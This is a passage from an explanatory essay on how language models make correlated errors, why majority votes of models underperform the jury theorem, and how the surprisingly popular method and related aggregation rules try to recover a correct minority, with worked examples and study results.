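For the same reason, it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. In the example above, a large crowd is equivalent to three independent voters, who would be right 64.8% of the time, close to the crowd's actual 67%. But suppose models are right 88% of the time on half of the questions and 32% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.33, yet the majority of a large crowd will be right on only half of the questions. A large vote's accuracy depends on how often the right answer is the most popular one.

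### Evidence that models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

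Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different makers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Such models may well have a common origin, and if they do, it is a mistake to count their shared answer as two votes.

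When two models are both wrong, they can choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time without copying each other or sharing a maker. Suppose that on every question, 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third. Two models that choose independently in these proportions will agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of the time.

Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

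κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions are expected to agree on 41% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.41). If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.32. Goel and colleagues applied the same principle to the models' answer probabilities instead of single answers. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

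Part of this rise may come from the kinds of errors that remain as models improve. A weak model guesses on many questions, and its wrong answers vary, while a strong model's remaining errors are more likely to involve a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and models give the true answer on those, they make up 4% of the apparent errors for a model that scores 50%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause, though mistakes in the key could still contribute.

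Models can also all get a question wrong without choosing the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied fairly evenly across questions, from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. On that basis, the models tended to share a wrong answer on about two-thirds of these questions, and the rest were just hard.

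### A vote on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. The majority vote of the 15 models was correct on 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

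The models' average accuracy was 74.6%. By the jury theorem, a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 84% of the time and wrong on 48 questions. The gap of about 14 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much correlated errors lowered the vote's accuracy.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points higher than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is too strong. The best model did beat the vote, but a user needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

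Two of the other figures are less striking when compared with chance. If fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% doesn't show that the models had legal knowledge between them. Chance also produces some agreement among wrong answers. If three models are wrong and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, the most popular option will receive 63% of their answers on average. If only one model is wrong, the figure is always 100%. Questions that few models missed may therefore have raised the 87% average.

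Some of the shared errors came from test questions that a model can't answer reliably no matter how much law it knows. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, another depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Possible causes of shared errors

An attractive wrong option can account for most of the agreement within one model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers that Ding's students collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples in each run. For each run whose most common answer was wrong, the researchers used other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent samples with those proportions and compared the agreement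 in the simulated and real runs.

The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA's science questions, and 59% to 78% on the AIME mathematics problems, which have no fixed options. A simulation that divided wrong answers evenly reproduced only 34% to 55% across the two tests. The fact that each question has its own most common wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement on GPQA.

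The rest may come from differences between the students' prompts, which could change the most common wrong answer from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues let the proportions vary between runs, their simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contained. When they tested five open models with a single prompt, the simpler simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. This is expected because separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws. But the method takes the most common wrong answer as given, so it can't explain why the model produces that answer most often.

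The position of the options may explain the preference. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) had 24 models answer 500 questions four times, moving each option to a new letter each time. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together more than their overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern grouped questions by the letter of the right answer, but it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. When Ali gave credit only for questions that a model got right in all four orders, little of the pattern remained.

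Larger models have weaker preferences for particular answer letters. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies based on proverbs, models with more than 4 billion parameters chose each letter about equally often, while one with 270 million chose D 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that assuming the same letter preference on every GPQA question explained little more than assuming that wrong answers were evenly divided. Position can still matter for particular models, as Ding found with GPT-4.1, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that large models share errors.

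Other shared habits in answering questions may also lead models to the same mistake. Manrique and colleagues noticed that models avoided options such as "both" and "none of the above" and chose a specific, plausible answer instead. All 15 models missed two questions where one of these options was correct. A model could make this error regardless of what it had read about Colombian law. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and that this trend was clearest in models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may teach different models similar habits.

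Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether pairs of models share more errors than the general attraction of the wrong options would explain. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. Pairs still shared more errors than this estimate predicted. The excess was about 17% of the largest possible amount for the pairs that wrote most alike and about 9% for the pairs that wrote least alike.

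Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. This measure weakly predicted shared errors, even after they allowed for similarity of meaning and for accuracy. The excess of shared errors may be overstated, because the calculation used each model's overall error rate, and questions that are hard for every model would also make a pair's errors coincide.

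Shared training text is the most natural explanation for why many models favor the same wrong answer, but there is little direct evidence for it. Krestnikov's small models learned a false rule when it was common in their training text, which shows that training text can cause such mistakes. Researchers haven't traced shared errors in large models to particular texts in the same way. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports strong negative correlations between an option's popularity and its correctness in every model family. But on the questions used, every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation.

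*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models' forecasts of events with people's. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' probabilities were too high or too low on largely the same topics where models later erred, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak support for the idea that models learn people's errors from text, because the comparison had only five topics and the correlation was −0.28 for questions resolved after the release.

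### What happens when models see each other's answers

Models can also discuss a question before they vote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied panels of models that judged debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one of them true. Each judge read the debate and chose a statement, then discussed the choice with the rest of the panel. The researchers had instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, to control which side began with a majority.

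In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges moved toward the majority during discussion, as people often do. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

A minority with the true belief did no better. This table shows how often minority judges changed their answers when the panel didn't have to agree:

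| Panel | Judges told the true belief | Judges told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges that started out correct changed their position more often than those that started out wrong. In mixed panels, judges that started out wrong changed more often. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of identical ones fell from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Requiring consensus in three-judge panels of identical models lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

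These results suggest that variety protects a correct minority, but the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause. More importantly, the false belief came from the judges' instructions. A judge that abandons it may be returning to the answer it learned in training, which would not happen if all the models had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

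Reading the debates made people more accurate, but discussing them afterwards did not. Individual human judges improved from 41% to 58% after a debate. In the groups that also held a discussion, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Koriat's pairs of students did worse than this when they discussed misleading statements about geography, perhaps because they had no opposing arguments to read first.

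### When a crowd of models helps

Averaging is more useful when the answers are numbers. If the true value is 100 and three models estimate 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105, which is closer than any of them. The errors partly cancel because they lie on both sides of the truth. If the estimates are 120, 130 and 140, the average is still 30 too high because all three errors are in the same direction.

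The same applies to averaging probabilities. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and it happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while their average forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. The average forecast's score is never worse than the average of the models' scores. But if both models wrongly favor Sydney as Australia's capital, their average does too, just as averaging one person's two answers keeps a mistake that both share.

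Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. That study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a real difference. Douven tested 15 models on 94 questions whose outcomes became known after every model's training data ended. Their simple average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

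Weighting the models worked better. Douven learned weights from 160 earlier questions with known outcomes, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241 on new questions, better than any single model. That is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and most of the improvement over the simple average came from a minority of the questions. The weights still show how combining models can help, because models tended to get larger weights when their errors differed from the others', whether or not those models were accurate. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when one of them gave a higher probability.

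Spiro found less variety among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 568 forecasting questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make them equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro concludes that they act as a single source with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, and this alone creates a high correlation. If half of the events happen and two models make unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all make in the same direction.

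In forecasting, researchers can also learn such corrections from past outcomes. For factual questions, they could learn which models to trust from questions with known answers. This would identify a minority of models that is right about Canberra only if those models also tend to resist other popular errors, and forecasting questions don't test whether they do.

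## How can predictions of other people's answers reveal a correct minority?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs only one question and no record of who was right before. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's *predicted vote share* is the average of the predictions for that answer. The method chooses the *surprisingly popular answer*, whose actual vote share is higher than its predicted vote share.

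Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Eighty wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of people will agree. The other 20 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they predict that 80% will say yes.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the 80 who say yes | 95% | 5% |
| Prediction of the 20 who say no | 80% | 20% |
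| Average prediction | 92% | 8% |
| Actual votes | 80% | 20% |

"No" gets 12 percentage points more than people predicted, so it wins with only a fifth of the votes.

These numbers are hypothetical, but Prelec and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 33 people at MIT this question. Those who said yes thought most others would agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the two groups' predictions were roughly symmetric and the method kept the majority's answer.

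Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. Nearly everyone knows that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and a majority vote counts that one fact once for every person who relies on it. The method subtracts the "yes" votes people predicted from the "yes" votes actually cast.

### Why the true answer beats its prediction

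Suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, and 60% would say so if it weren't. "Yes" wins a majority vote in both cases, so the vote doesn't reveal which is true. People who know these two percentages but aren't sure which case is real will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say "yes". If the actual share is 60%, it will be below the average prediction, so "no", the correct answer, will be surprisingly popular.

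The same argument works in general. Let *a* be the share of people who give the true answer, and *b* the share who would give that same answer if it were false. Someone who thinks the answer is true with probability *q* should predict that its share will be

qa + (1 − q)b = a − (1 − q)(a − b).

If *a* is larger than *b*, everyone who isn't certain of the truth predicts a value below *a*, so the average prediction is also below *a*.

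The first example fits this formula if everyone would say yes in the world where Philadelphia is the capital, and those who say yes are 75% sure. For the answer "no", *a* is 20% and *b* is 0. People who say yes give "no" a probability of 0.25, so they predict that 0.25 × 20% = 5% of people will say no. People who say no are certain, so they predict 20%.

Prelec and colleagues prove a theorem for questions with two possible answers. They assume a very large number of respondents, each with a private piece of evidence that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Respondents all start from the same prior probabilities, know how common each kind of evidence would be if each answer were true, and use Bayes' rule to update on their own evidence. They vote for the answer they find more likely. If some of them vote for the wrong answer, respondents will on average underestimate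 the true answer's share of the vote.

The theorem doesn't need to assume that *a* is larger than *b*, because this follows from its other assumptions. People who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote against it. If both groups reason correctly, votes for the answer must be more common when it is true.

People don't know how many would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but the result still holds for some simpler ways of predicting. If everyone considers only the world that seems more likely to them, people who are right predict *a* and people who are wrong predict *b*, so the average prediction is still below *a*. If people have no idea how others will answer and all predict an even split, the method picks the same answer as a majority vote.

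Predictions of others' answers are harder to get from machines than from people. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) trained extra models to predict how a group of classifiers would vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) argues that the method does worse than a majority vote when the respondents are language models.

### Why confidence can't do the same job

A simpler method is to add up people's confidence in each answer. On questions that most people get wrong, this tends to increase the wrong answer's lead, because people in the majority also tend to be more confident. In Koriat's 2008 experiment, wrong answers to these questions received 77% of the votes and, based on his averages, about 78% of the total confidence.

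Adding up each side's confidence would rarely let a small minority win, even if its members were more confident. With two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so one person can count at most twice as much as another, and a minority of less than a third can never win.

Other formulas could give confident people more weight, but Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula based only on votes and confidence can always find the truth. They compare two questions answered by ideal respondents:

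| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share who say yes if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who say yes if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

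The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule. For someone who says yes to Philadelphia, the calculation is (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The votes and the confidence are identical on the two questions, so any rule that uses only these gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. But the predictions differ. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the surprisingly popular answer is right both times.

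People who correctly answer no to the Philadelphia question are surer than the majority here, so the problem doesn't depend on confidence inversion. Prelec and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any observed votes and confidence and any possible answer, some set of priors and evidence would produce those data with that answer true.

### When nobody knows

Suppose that nobody in a group of 100 has learned the capital of Australia. Eighty guess Sydney and 20 guess Canberra. As in Koriat's self-consistency model, the 20 happened to think of different things from the other 80. They have no reason to expect to be in a small minority, so they predict that only 35% of the group will say Sydney, while the other 80 predict 85%. The average prediction is (80 × 85 + 20 × 35) / 100 = 75%. The actual share is 80%, so Sydney is surprisingly popular and the method chooses the wrong answer.

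The theorem doesn't guarantee the correct answer here because the votes contain no information about the truth. The same 80% would guess Sydney whether or not it was the capital, so *a* equals *b*. Ideal respondents would predict exactly 80%, and the method would select neither answer. With real respondents, errors in predicting each other's answers determine the result.

Unlike the minority in the Philadelphia example, the people who guessed Canberra didn't realize that most others would disagree with them. They predicted that 65% would agree, while the people who knew about Harrisburg predicted that 80% would disagree. The method is therefore well suited to a question most people get wrong when some people have learned the answer and realize that others haven't, but not when the right answers are lucky guesses.

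Small gaps are also unreliable because of sampling error. In a random sample of 50 people from a population where 80% say Sydney, the share who say so has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec had already compared actual with predicted votes in the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method he published in 2004 to reward honest answers that nobody can check, such as whether a scientist has ever left out inconvenient data. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used truth-telling incentives in a 2012 survey of questionable research practices.

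Each respondent gives an answer and predicts the share of each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives the score

ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here *x_j* is the actual share of people who give answer *j*, *y_j* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and *p_j* is the respondent's own prediction. The first part is high when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero when a prediction is exactly right. The positive number α sets how much the penalty counts.

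In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means of the predicted shares are 91.8% for "yes" and 6.6% for "no". The answer "yes" scores ln(0.80 / 0.918) = −0.14, and "no" scores ln(0.20 / 0.066) = 1.11. If α is 1, people who say yes lose another 0.14 for predicting 95% when the actual share was 80%, for a total of −0.28. People who say no predicted the shares exactly, so their total stays at 1.11.

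The scoring rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A scientist who has left out data should expect more "yes" answers than the group predicts on average, because that average includes predictions from scientists who have never done it. Likewise, a scientist who has never left out data should expect more "no" answers than predicted. A truthful answer therefore has the highest expected score if the group is large and everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that respondents share a prior, but the researcher doesn't need to know it.

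The truth serum rewards honest answers, which can still be false. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital should say so, because they expect "yes" to be surprisingly popular, even though they will get a low score once the votes are counted. The serum can even reward honest answers about whether people like a painting, a question with no right answer. The 2017 paper makes the further claim that, on factual questions, the surprisingly popular answer is the true one. Researchers later developed other forms of peer prediction, which can also serve as rewards for training a model.

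Someone who wants a particular answer to win under the surprisingly popular method could predict a lower share for it than they really expect, which would make its actual share look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to set respondents' payments, to discourage this.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, counting a question again when a different group answered it:

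| Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 50 statements about US state capitals | 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 people at MIT, as separate groups |
| 80 true-or-false trivia statements | 39 online workers |
| 80 images of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists |
| 90 artworks, priced above or below $30,000 | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, as separate groups |

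Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where respondents had stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, although that difference could be due to chance. After a correction for chance agreement with the right answers, the method did best in every study.

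The improvement was largest on state capitals, where errors fell by 48% relative to a majority vote. Every statement named the state's most populous city as its capital, so many resembled the Philadelphia question. This is a nearly ideal test of the method because one obvious cue misleads people, and anyone who knows the right answer can guess why others don't. Across these three groups, people who rejected a statement predicted on average that 49% of respondents would accept it, while people who accepted it predicted 73%.

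The trivia study is a harder test and closer to the general problem of popular false beliefs. Prelec and colleagues chose 80 statements so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong on 39 and right on 39, with two ties. For example, only 30% of people in the pilot accepted the true statement that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. The method made only 14% fewer errors than a majority vote. If the majority was again wrong on about 40 statements, the method was still wrong on roughly 34.

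One reason is that respondents had little idea what others would say. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When predictions are this close to an even split, the method can seldom overturn a majority. People may find it easier to predict that others will make a well-known mistake about a city than to predict what strangers believe about Mozambique.

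The art study shows a different way for a majority to be wrong. Most artworks are cheap, so it is reasonable for someone who doesn't recognize a piece to guess a low price. Everyone's guess draws on this knowledge, so a vote counts it many times. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method classified a piece as expensive when about 25% of respondents did, because people expected so few votes for a high price.

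Even a method that works perfectly would be hard to distinguish from majority voting in a small study. In simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, so there were few errors left to correct. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the method's advantage was statistically significant in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies, though majority voting never had a significant advantage.

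### Predicting games and elections

The method has had mixed results in forecasting. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* reported that it beat every alternative on a season of American football. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* later corrected a coding error. The method had predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, not 174, which was slightly worse than a majority vote among the same self-described experts.

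A tiny gap between actual and predicted support can overturn a correct majority. Only 22% of these respondents expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20% would pick the Browns. The method therefore chose the Browns, and the Steelers won. In another game, 42% picked the Seattle Seahawks when people had predicted 34%, and the Seahawks won. The method treats these cases alike because its choice depends only on which share is higher, not by how much. Any fringe belief could be chosen in the same way if it were slightly more common than people thought.

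Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies. They covered 216 football games, 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections and 465 basketball games. This table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Predictions and respondents | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
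|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all respondents | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly fans from online forums | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

As Rutchick and colleagues had expected, the method did best among people who had demonstrated their knowledge, but the differences were small. Among the football experts, it got one more game right than confidence-weighted voting. It did worst among people who merely described themselves as experts on politics. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat all three ways of combining votes in every row.

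These results are weak evidence about factual questions, because nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game, while somebody in a large group probably knows the capital of Pennsylvania. Informed fans have only slightly better evidence than others, so their votes depend only a little on which team will win. This makes the difference between *a* and *b* so small that errors in people's predictions can easily exceed it.

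### More than two answers

When a question has three or more possible answers, more than one can get more support than predicted, and the one that exceeds its prediction by the most may be false. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) gives an example in which ideal respondents report probabilities instead of votes. The first of three answers is true and receives an average probability of 43.1%, while the second is false and receives 27.4%. Respondents with one kind of evidence predict averages of 42.9% for the first and 24.8% for the second, so the true answer exceeds their prediction by 0.2 percentage points and the false one by 2.6.

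Prelec and colleagues have a version for multiple-choice questions that also uses who made each prediction. Each answer *k* gets the score

V(k) = v_k × Σ_i (p_ki / p_ik),

where *v_k* is its share of the votes and *p_ki* is the share that people who chose *k* predict for answer *i*. The sum includes *k* itself, for which the ratio is 1. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores 0.20 × (1 + 0.80/0.05) = 3.4, and "yes" scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.05/0.80) = 0.85, so "no" wins.

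The sum estimates how common an answer would have seemed before anyone knew the truth. For "no" it is 17, which implies an expected share of 1/17, or about 6%. The actual share of 20% is 3.4 times as large. This version identifies the correct answer if the people who choose each answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. The example from Chen and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because people who favor the other two answers give the first answer a higher probability than its own supporters do.

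Asking for full predictions becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and applying the method directly would mean asking people to predict the share of votes for each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore introduces a version that needs only partial votes and predictions.

### Rival methods

Other researchers ask people for probabilities and predictions of the average probability. We can compare their methods using the ideal version of the Philadelphia example, in which 80 people are 75% sure that Philadelphia is the capital and 20 are certain that it isn't. The average probability is 60%. If Philadelphia really were the capital, everyone would be 75% sure, so the average would be 75%. The 80 therefore predict an average of 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 71%, and the 20 predict 60%.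 The mean prediction across all 100 people is 69%.

| Method | How it works | Result for "Philadelphia is the capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Averages the probabilities | 60% |
| Minimal pivoting | Adds the gap between the actual and the predicted average (60 − 69 = −9) | 51% |
| Surprisingly confident | Checks whether the actual average is above or below the predicted one | No |
| Meta-probability weighting | Gives people more weight the further their own probability is from the average they predict | 15% |
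| Population-mean-based aggregation | Works out what the average would be in each possible world and finds the closest match | No |

Minimal pivoting, by Palley and Soll, moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough to reverse it. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) introduced meta-probability weighting. People with unusual evidence should know that their views differ from the average, so the gap between a person's own view and the average they predict can identify experts. In this example, each of the 20 people who know the answer gets 16 times the weight of each of the others.

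Martinie and colleagues tested their method with 459 people and 500 true-or-false science statements at school level. They scored its forecasts out of 100, with 100 being perfect. After an adjustment that made its probabilities more extreme, the method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average with the same adjustment and 3.4 points higher than adjusted minimal pivoting. Most of the improvement came from harder statements, where a crowd is more likely to contain both experts and novices. They didn't compare their method with the surprisingly popular method. Their method assumes that people with unusual views have better evidence, so it would also give a large weight to someone who is certain of a conspiracy theory and knows that others reject it.

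*Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, by the same team, describes a related way to find such people. Chen and colleagues explain that, unlike vote counting, the surprisingly confident method gives more influence to people with more informative evidence.

Chen and colleagues propose population-mean-based aggregation, which works for any number of answers. With two answers, it needs two people who disagree. In the example, one person gives a 75% probability that Philadelphia is the capital and predicts that the average probability across everyone will be 71.25%. Another person gives 0% and predicts 60%. If each prediction is an average of the results expected when Philadelphia is and isn't the capital, weighted by that person's probabilities, the average must be 75% if it is the capital and 60% if it isn't. The actual average is 60%, so Philadelphia isn't the capital.

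Chen and colleagues had 199 participants at the National University of Singapore estimate the prices of 20 digital artworks. Their method correctly classified 12 of the 20 as cheaper or more expensive, while the surprisingly popular rule, applied to average probabilities, classified 10 correctly. This difference could be due to chance. Labeling all 20 as cheaper would have been correct for 11. For 16 of the 20, the gap between the actual and predicted averages was too small to distinguish from zero.

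These methods also need people's evidence to be mostly independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues warn that this is unrealistic for political questions if everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources. If all those sources reported the same false story, nobody's predictions would reveal that it was false.

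## Does predicting other models' answers reveal a correct minority of models?

With people, the surprisingly popular method did best on questions about state capitals, where some respondents knew the answer and could guess why others didn't. To use it on language models, a researcher asks them to answer a question and predict how other models will answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* and found that the method did about as well as a majority vote.

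### Five ways to combine 25 answers

The study used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters: one from Google's Gemma 3 family, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. Every question had two possible answers. There were 100 questions each from BoolQ (ordinary yes-or-no questions), Com2Sense (whether a short scenario makes sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ended), and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

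Each model answered each question 25 times. In separate prompts, it estimated "what percentage of language models" would answer yes, and gave an answer with its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared a majority vote with four other rules. One takes the single most confident answer, two weight the votes by stated confidence or by predicted popularity, and the last picks the surprisingly popular answer. This table averages their results across models at temperature 1, with four models instead of five for Com2Sense:

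| Questions | One answer | Majority | Most confident | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by prediction | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 49.7% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 50.5% |

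No rule beat a single answer on all four sets, even though each needed at least 25 times as many answers. On BoolQ, the surprisingly popular method was two percentage points more accurate than a single answer. On forecasts, every rule did about as well as a coin toss.

The Com2Sense row is poor evidence that voting does serious harm, because its figures are hard to reconcile. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but the majority of 25 answers was right only 38.9% of the time. Even if every correct majority were unanimous, about 39% of the answers would have to be right on the questions the majority missed. Votes that close should often change when the model answers again, but the leading answer changed in only 1.5% of cases between temperatures 0.7 and 1, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

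Across all four sets, the leading answer changed between the two temperatures in 2.9% of 1,575 cases. The rate was 0.4% for Gemma and 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. A higher temperature varies a model's individual answers, but it seldom changes the leading answer.

Stated confidence didn't help either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it followed expected agreement nearly as closely as it followed accuracy. On the HLE questions, four of the five models were right less often in their most confident answer than in a typical one. GPT-OSS-120B was right 2.8% of the time in its most confident answer and 11.7% in a typical one. This is consistent with confidence inversion on questions that most models get wrong, but it is only a hint, because the difference for GPT-OSS-120B is about three questions out of 35 and the two figures come from different prompts.

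Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was correct. Several pairs of models gave positively correlated answers, at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. The researchers conclude that models share tendencies that don't come from shared knowledge. A shared preference for one letter could produce some of this agreement. Two models that independently choose B 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time will agree on 28% of strings, compared with 25% if they chose the letters evenly. The experiment shows that shared tendencies exist, but not how many of the models' errors on real questions they cause.

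### Why the predictions changed so little

The surprisingly popular column is close to the majority column in three of the four rows, and the design makes this likely. Suppose a model answers Sydney in all 25 samples and predicts that 85% of models will do the same. Sydney wins because it has more votes than predicted. The method can overturn a majority only if the average prediction exceeds the actual share, which is impossible when the vote is unanimous and difficult when it is nearly unanimous. The researchers also recorded missing predictions as 50%, which always favors the majority.

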